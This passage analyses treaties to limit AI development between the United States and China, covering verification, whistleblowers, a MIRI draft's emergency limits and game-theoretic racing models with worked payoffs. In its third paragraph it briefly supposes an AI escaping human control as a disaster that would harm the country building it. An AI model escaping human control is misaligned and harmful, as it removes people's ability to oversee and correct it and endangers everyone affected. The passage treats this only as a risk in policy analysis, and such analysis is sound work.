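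Governments ordered most of the weapons in the historical cases, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz, following an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list this among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A company might break a limit without its government's knowledge, and the other country would have to decide whether the government was unwilling or unable to stop it. The Allies had the same argument about Germany in 1920. But companies have thousands of employees who change jobs and talk, which makes a large project harder to keep secret. That probably applies more to the United States than to China, where the state has more control over what employees can reveal. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore expose the United States, the stronger side, more than China.

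AI could also outgrow a limit in a year or two, whereas scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the treaty banning all nuclear tests. METR's assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). To keep up, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical staff tighten limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it, so either could undo a new limit that hurt it more than it hurt its rival.

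The difference most favourable to an agreement is that a country that cheated might destroy itself. Germany's secret tanks endangered France, but an AI that escaped human control would also endanger the country that built it. Governments disagree about how likely this is, but the risk can reduce the incentive to cheat. In the wide-gap example, if a successful secret project had a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that left the cheat with nothing, the detection rate needed for the agreement to hold would fall from 86 to about 54 per cent.

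Tan is much more pessimistic about countries that are already racing. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the winner's prize is 100, the loser gets nothing, and finishing the project costs 10. Whoever deploys first has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs each country 1,000. The first country can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The second can expect −200, because it suffers the same disaster with no chance of the prize. Each therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. A worse disaster wouldn't change the choice, since it would lower both results equally.

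The conclusion depends on each country believing that the other will go ahead anyway. If China expects the United States to hold back, it compares −130 for going ahead with 0 for holding back, and holds back too. Tan contrasts the racing model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of going first. The two models are compatible if the first describes countries that expect each other to race and the second describes countries that can still choose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

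Tan proposes sharing the prize so that coming second is less bad. In the simplified example, the second country would need about 44 per cent of it before neither country preferred to go first. That is far more than China could expect from access to chips, and the United States would be unlikely to promise that much while it was ahead. Monitoring would require a smaller sacrifice because it addresses the belief that the rival will race anyway. But Tan warns that monitoring slows a race only during development and adds instability near the end, when a country close to success may decide to break the agreement. The agreement would then hold only if that country feared disaster more than losing, and inspectors could not measure either fear.
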